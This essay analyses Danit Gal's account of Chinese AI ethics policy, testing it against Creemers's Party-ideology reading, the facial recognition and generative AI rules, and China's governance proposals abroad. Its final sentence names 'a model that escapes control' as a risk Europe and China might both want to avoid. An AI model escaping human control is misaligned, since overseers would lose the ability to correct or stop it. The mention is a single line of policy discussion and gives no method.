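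In 2025 the Cyberspace Administration and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, jointly issued rules specifically on facial recognition, effective 1 June. The rules do not apply to research or to training algorithms, an exemption that CSET's translation, *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025), calls a loophole. They cover the use of facial information to identify an individual, according to Hunton's *China Releases New Rules Regarding the Use of Facial Recognition Technology*. Software that labels a passer-by as Uighur without establishing who the person is might therefore fall outside them. The rules make Gal's account of smart cities more hopeful where companies are concerned, but they do little to answer the objection about Xinjiang.

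Gal expected a national credit law to protect privacy in the social credit system. In early 2021 the system was still based mainly on policy documents, as DigiChina pointed out, though the new Civil Code let people request corrections to their credit information. The privacy law has since addressed her complaint about opaque scores more directly. When an automated decision has a major influence on someone's rights and interests, that person can demand an explanation and refuse a decision made by software alone. A resident with a bad city score could try to invoke this right and, if the city refused, go to court. The resident would have to show that the score had a major influence on them, and citizens seldom win such cases.

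## Are Western readings too simple, and does hers leave out the state's aims?

Gal objects to two Western readings of China. In her Nesta essay, she criticises the "western misconception that China lacks debate around AI ethics". In her interview with Costigan, she objects to people concluding from the 2017 AI plan that "China wants to control the world". She adds that they often link the plan to a remark by Vladimir Putin about AI and world power, which they take out of context. She thinks people take Chinese policy "at face value with a devilish spin because it serves their interests", but she doesn't say who these people are or what they gain.

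Her evidence against the second reading comes from the Chinese researchers and practitioners she knew. Some of them wanted to build conscious AI because they thought AI without consciousness would not care about humans and would therefore be more dangerous. This is a good reason to think well of those researchers, but they did not write the State Council's plan, and a ministry may fund their work for other reasons.

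Gal is also inconsistent in warning against taking the plan at face value while mostly taking the 2019 principles that way. Some of China's critics make the opposite mistake and believe only the threatening documents. It is safer to check what the state did after publishing either kind of document.

### Did Western observers think China had no debate?

Gal names nobody who holds this misconception, but outsiders' reactions to the Beijing AI Principles in 2019 offer one way to check for it. Elsa Kania and Helen Toner of Georgetown University discussed the principles in *Beyond the Arms Race Narrative*, a Future of Life Institute podcast episode. TechNode, an English-language news site on Chinese technology, published an analysis, and the law firm CMS posted a short comment, *Why does Beijing suddenly care about AI ethics?* (2019).

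| | Is there a debate? | Are the drafters sincere? | Will the principles restrain the state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kania | Yes, and she is encouraged by it | She applauds their efforts, but notes that principles can also improve a country's image | She doubts it where social stability and state security are at stake |
| Toner | Yes | She calls such ideas "well-meaning" | She sees no enforcement mechanism |
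| TechNode | Yes, and the principles add a Chinese voice to a Western conversation | Probably | Hard to believe, given how China uses AI |
| CMS | Yes, Chinese policy circles seem willing to discuss privacy openly | It would be easy to dismiss the talk of privacy as disingenuous | No prediction |

MIT Technology Review was more hopeful, suggesting that Beijing might be willing to rethink how it uses AI (CMS quotes the passage and EISMD reposted it). The British foreign ministry's blog, FCDO (2019), reported in July that China was paying more attention to AI ethics.

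None of these observers thought that China lacked a debate. Some doubted whether the debate would change the government's behaviour, and Gal's essay does little to resolve that doubt. But these observers are a biased sample, because someone who believed that China had no debate would probably not have reviewed its principles, so we can't tell from their reactions how common that belief was.

There is better evidence that some Westerners hold a related misconception, that the Chinese public doesn't care about privacy. In 2018 Robin Li of Baidu claimed that Chinese people were often willing to trade privacy for convenience. Roberts and colleagues point out that some Western commentators took this as a description of public opinion, although the remark had caused a fierce backlash on Chinese social media. Costigan also interviewed Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI. Ding saw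 a Western tendency to treat Chinese people as "willing conspirators" of their government, which he found dehumanizing.

People could make such mistakes without being self-interested. Baidu and Tencent had set out their ideas on AI ethics in 2018, but mostly in Chinese, and TechNode observed that few people abroad knew of them. Roberts and colleagues add that Chinese institutions were slow to produce ethics frameworks after the 2017 plan. The claim that China had published little on the subject was roughly accurate in 2018 but out of date by the summer of 2019.

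Some Western specialists agreed with Gal about the plan. Kania, who helped to translate it, thought that its talk of leading the world was typical of Chinese science plans and partly meant for officials at home. As far as she could tell, the government had never published an English version. The plan also acknowledges that China lags behind developed countries in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, according to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). "Control the world" is therefore a poor summary. But the plan also calls for civilian AI to be adopted quickly in national defence, which can worry a foreign defence ministry even when it is described accurately.

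The distrust was mutual. When an advisory board to the US Defense Department published AI principles in October 2019, Chinese writers dismissed them as "false ethics" because the principles did not renounce AI-enabled lethal weapons, according to CSET's *Chinese Reaction to Fall 2019 U.S. AI-Related Initiatives*.

### What does her evidence support?

Readers can easily confuse three claims: that China has a debate on AI ethics, that the participants are sincere, and that the debate limits what the state does.

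Gal is right that Western readings are too simple. The debate reached well beyond the committees she describes. Mao (2022), in *Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China*, describes "vibrant online discussions" of AI's effects on society. When users protested in August 2019 against the privacy terms of ZAO, an app that put their faces into film clips, regulators told its parent company to correct the problem, and authorities soon issued rules requiring online services to label such material, MERICS reports.

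Gal's evidence for sincerity covers researchers, and MERICS also believes many Chinese scholars genuinely want to make AI beneficial. MERICS is more doubtful about companies. Megvii set up an AI ethics committee to oversee its principles, but one of the foreign members it listed said he had never joined.

Her evidence doesn't show that the debate restrains the state, and her complaint that privacy law did not limit the government suggests that it doesn't. She counts "unprecedented government support" among the strengths of the Chinese discussions. That support makes principles more likely to become rules for companies, but it also gives officials a say in which questions the committees take up. *China's Artificial Intelligence Ethics Policy Development in an Emergent Community of Practice* (2022) describes the policy as the work of a fairly stable group of officials, academics and companies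 that government actors cultivate and lead.

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official cited in Costigan's feature, gives a military example of how little a principle can restrict a government. China told the United Nations that it supported a ban on using lethal autonomous weapons, though not on developing them. It also defined the weapons so narrowly that, in Scharre's view, nothing would meet the definition.

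### Social stability in the 2017 plan

The 2017 plan's paragraph on what AI can do for society begins with education, medical care, pensions and the courts, where AI should make services more precise and improve people's lives. It also describes systems that can quickly detect changes in how groups think and feel, and respond to them on their own initiative. These would give AI an "irreplaceable role" in maintaining social stability, the leadership's term for public order and the absence of unrest. A later part of the plan calls for video analysis, biometric identification and "intelligent" police products.

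The next paragraph of the plan describes AI as a possible threat to stability because it may change employment and violate privacy. The aim of stability thus gives the state a reason both to restrain AI and to use it on its citizens.

Gal's Nesta essay never mentions social stability. It cites the plan only as the start of an official process for debating ethics. She almost certainly knew the passage, since Eugeniu Han quotes from it on the first page of his essay on smart cities, which she discusses. The omission weakens her conclusion that China differs mainly in scale, because if the government wants to know what groups of people are thinking, pervasive monitoring is one of its aims.

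Gal had come closer to discussing the state's aims a year earlier, in her East Asia chapter. According to Heath's summary of Gal, Robin Li's call to share "Chinese wisdom" on AI ethics included the government's twelve "core socialist values", an official list of values for the nation, society and the individual. The chapter also cites a national textbook on engineering ethics, which teaches that "the group precedes the individual" and that obligation precedes rights. The Nesta essay mentions Li's proposal again, but only as an offer of "distinct Chinese wisdom", and omits the socialist values and the textbook.

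This matters for her treatment of harmony, the one concept she presents as a Chinese philosophical exception, because harmony is also one of the twelve core socialist values and an official political slogan. A drafter like Yi Zeng may use the word in its philosophical sense, but an official may still read it as the slogan.

### Does Party ideology explain the principles?

Rogier Creemers, a specialist in Chinese law at Leiden University, wrote the essay that follows Gal's in the Nesta collection. He agrees that the Chinese principles closely resemble Western ones, and asks whether they are a "hypocritical charade" or come from a different worldview. He argues that Communist Party ideology is the best framework for understanding how China's leaders intend to steer AI.

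In his account, the Party believes that society obeys objective laws, as nature does, and that leaders who understand these laws can engineer society. They have lacked the information to do this, because local governments send unreliable reports and ministries keep incompatible records. AI and big data seem to solve this problem. The Party also believes that it alone understands the laws well enough to ensure progress. It therefore treats conflict as a sign that somebody has made a mistake, and it grants individual rights only as long as they don't obstruct its programme.

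Creemers thinks the leadership cares about more than control. He writes that it sees a satisfied population as an efficient way to stay in power, and so has good reason to use AI for medical care and teaching in poor regions. He also writes that a machine that makes its own decisions threatens the Party's monopoly on political decisions. If he is right, the repeated demand for "controllable" AI has a political motive as well as a safety one.

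His theory fits the 2017 plan better than the 2019 principles. He quotes two sets of principles in his introduction but never returns to them. His account of ideology gives no reason to expect the Beijing AI Principles to let people withdraw their data or to encourage research on superintelligence. Gal's explanation, that the drafters were researchers who knew the international literature, fits those passages better.

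Later policy does support Creemers on who is in charge. The general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued the 2022 policy on research ethics that is the basis for the AI ethics reviews, according to CSET's translation, *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2025). An earlier draft, also translated by CSET, names Xi Jinping Thought as its guide. But such preambles are routine in Chinese policy and reveal little about what a review committee will ask.

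MERICS applies a similar argument to individual phrases. The Governance Principles call for AI to rest on "safeguarding societal security and respecting human rights", in New America's translation. MERICS takes "societal security" to mean stability, which places the collective good, as the Party defines it, above individual freedom, and says that "human rights" does not imply liberal democratic values. Both readings fit how the government has acted, though the sentence doesn't rank the two aims. MERICS's reading of "human-machine harmony" is more speculative. It suggests that the phrase may be meant to prepare people for more monitoring by AI, based on the 2017 plan's call for "public opinion guidance". Zeng's explanation was far more benign, and MERICS has no direct evidence that the committee had monitoring in mind.

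Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch told Costigan that the Party controlled people long before it had computers, through household registration, work units and political files. Market reforms weakened this system because many people now worked for private companies, and the state began to use technology to make up for the lost control. Outside Xinjiang, she said, a "police cloud" tracks and predicts dissent, and the authorities have collected DNA from people with no connection to crime. This history supports Creemers, because the state wanted to control people before it had AI and then used AI as a new way to do so.

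Like Gal, Wang compared China with other countries. She warned that others also collect biometric data, "in particular" the United States, where the law had not caught up with the technology. But she made the comparison to warn about abuse everywhere, whereas Gal's comparisons tend to make China look less unusual.

### A reply on Gal's behalf

Gal has published no answer to these arguments, so most of this reply is a reconstruction. She could first point out that the Nesta collection divided the topics, with her covering the ethics debate and its application to four public services, and Creemers covering ideology a few pages later. That is a good reason to treat the state's aims briefly, but not to leave them out of a conclusion about what is unique to China.

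She could also argue that a concern for stability often supports ethics. People who lose their savings because an app leaked their data, or lose their jobs to an algorithm, may protest, so a government that fears protest has reason to discipline the companies responsible. Creemers's remark about a satisfied population supports this, as does Shen's *Chinese AI gets ethical guidelines for the first time*, which connects the Ethical Norms of 2021 with Beijing's campaign against the influence of large technology companies. This argument is the best defence of Gal's optimism, but it gives the state no reason to protect people whom it regards as the threat to stability.

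Gal made the last part of the reply herself. She argued in 2020 that shared concerns were an opportunity for global cooperation, and that everyone was "in the same boat, using very similar oars". Countries can cooperate on medical data or the safety of self-driving cars without agreeing about policing. MERICS, though suspicious, also recommended that Europe work with China where their interests overlap.

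### The generative AI rules

China's later rules on algorithms reflect both motives. Rules on recommendation systems, such as those that choose what appears in a news feed, took effect in March 2022. The Cyberspace Administration, China's internet censor, was mainly interested in how algorithms spread information, but it also addressed their effects on consumers and on the working conditions of delivery riders and other platform workers, according to the talk abstract *AI Ethics and Governance in China*.

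The rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, are more explicit about the state's aims. Article 4 first requires providers and users to uphold core socialist values. It forbids them to generate content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or that undermines national unity and social stability. It also sets requirements similar to the EU's, including measures against discrimination, respect for privacy and greater transparency. The rules apply to services for the public in mainland China and exempt organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the public.

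The second half of that article supports Gal's reading, since it sets binding rules on discrimination, privacy and transparency, which all appear in the principles she described. But the first half covers core socialist values and social stability, the two subjects her essay left out. A chatbot that answers truthfully about a banned protest may satisfy every principle China shares with Europe and still break the rules.

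### China's proposals abroad

Chinese diplomats have promoted the cooperation Gal hoped for. An official Chinese position on AI ethics, quoted in slides from CAIML, a research centre in Vienna, calls for an international agreement with wide participation and opposes "exclusive groups". In October 2023 Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative. The government followed it with a longer plan at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. The plan describes AI as an "international public good", according to Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Premier Li Qiang also proposed a new world organisation for cooperation on AI at the conference.

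China also has a counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries. In February 2025, Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that includes Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of AI, which were both among the institutions that wrote the Beijing AI Principles. Gal was right that people at such institutions would matter and that foreigners would find common ground with them.

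The proposals are also consistent with Creemers's account. The 2023 initiative asks countries to respect one another's sovereignty and opposes the use of AI to interfere in another state's "social systems and social order". That language protects countries from foreign manipulation, but also governments from foreign criticism of how they keep order. At home, the State Council's main AI policy of 2025 emphasizes speed. CSET's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* describes it as encouraging adoption in virtually every industry and part of society by 2035.

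Recent scholarship fully supports neither side. Bell (2026), in *How Confucian Communism Can (and Should) Inform Human-Machine Interaction*, describes a political system that is officially Marxist and increasingly draws on Confucian tradition for legitimacy. He considers both traditions rich resources for thinking about how humans should live with machines. If he is right, the philosophical harmony in Gal's essay and the Party ideology in Creemers's are harder to separate than either essay suggests. In 2020, Roberts and colleagues expected similar principles to lead to different outcomes in China and the West, and Lim and Akdemir's comparison of court policies found that pattern six years later.

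Europe and China can most easily agree on risks that neither side wants, such as a medical AI system that fails or a model that escapes control. They are much less likely to agree on risks the state poses to its citizens.
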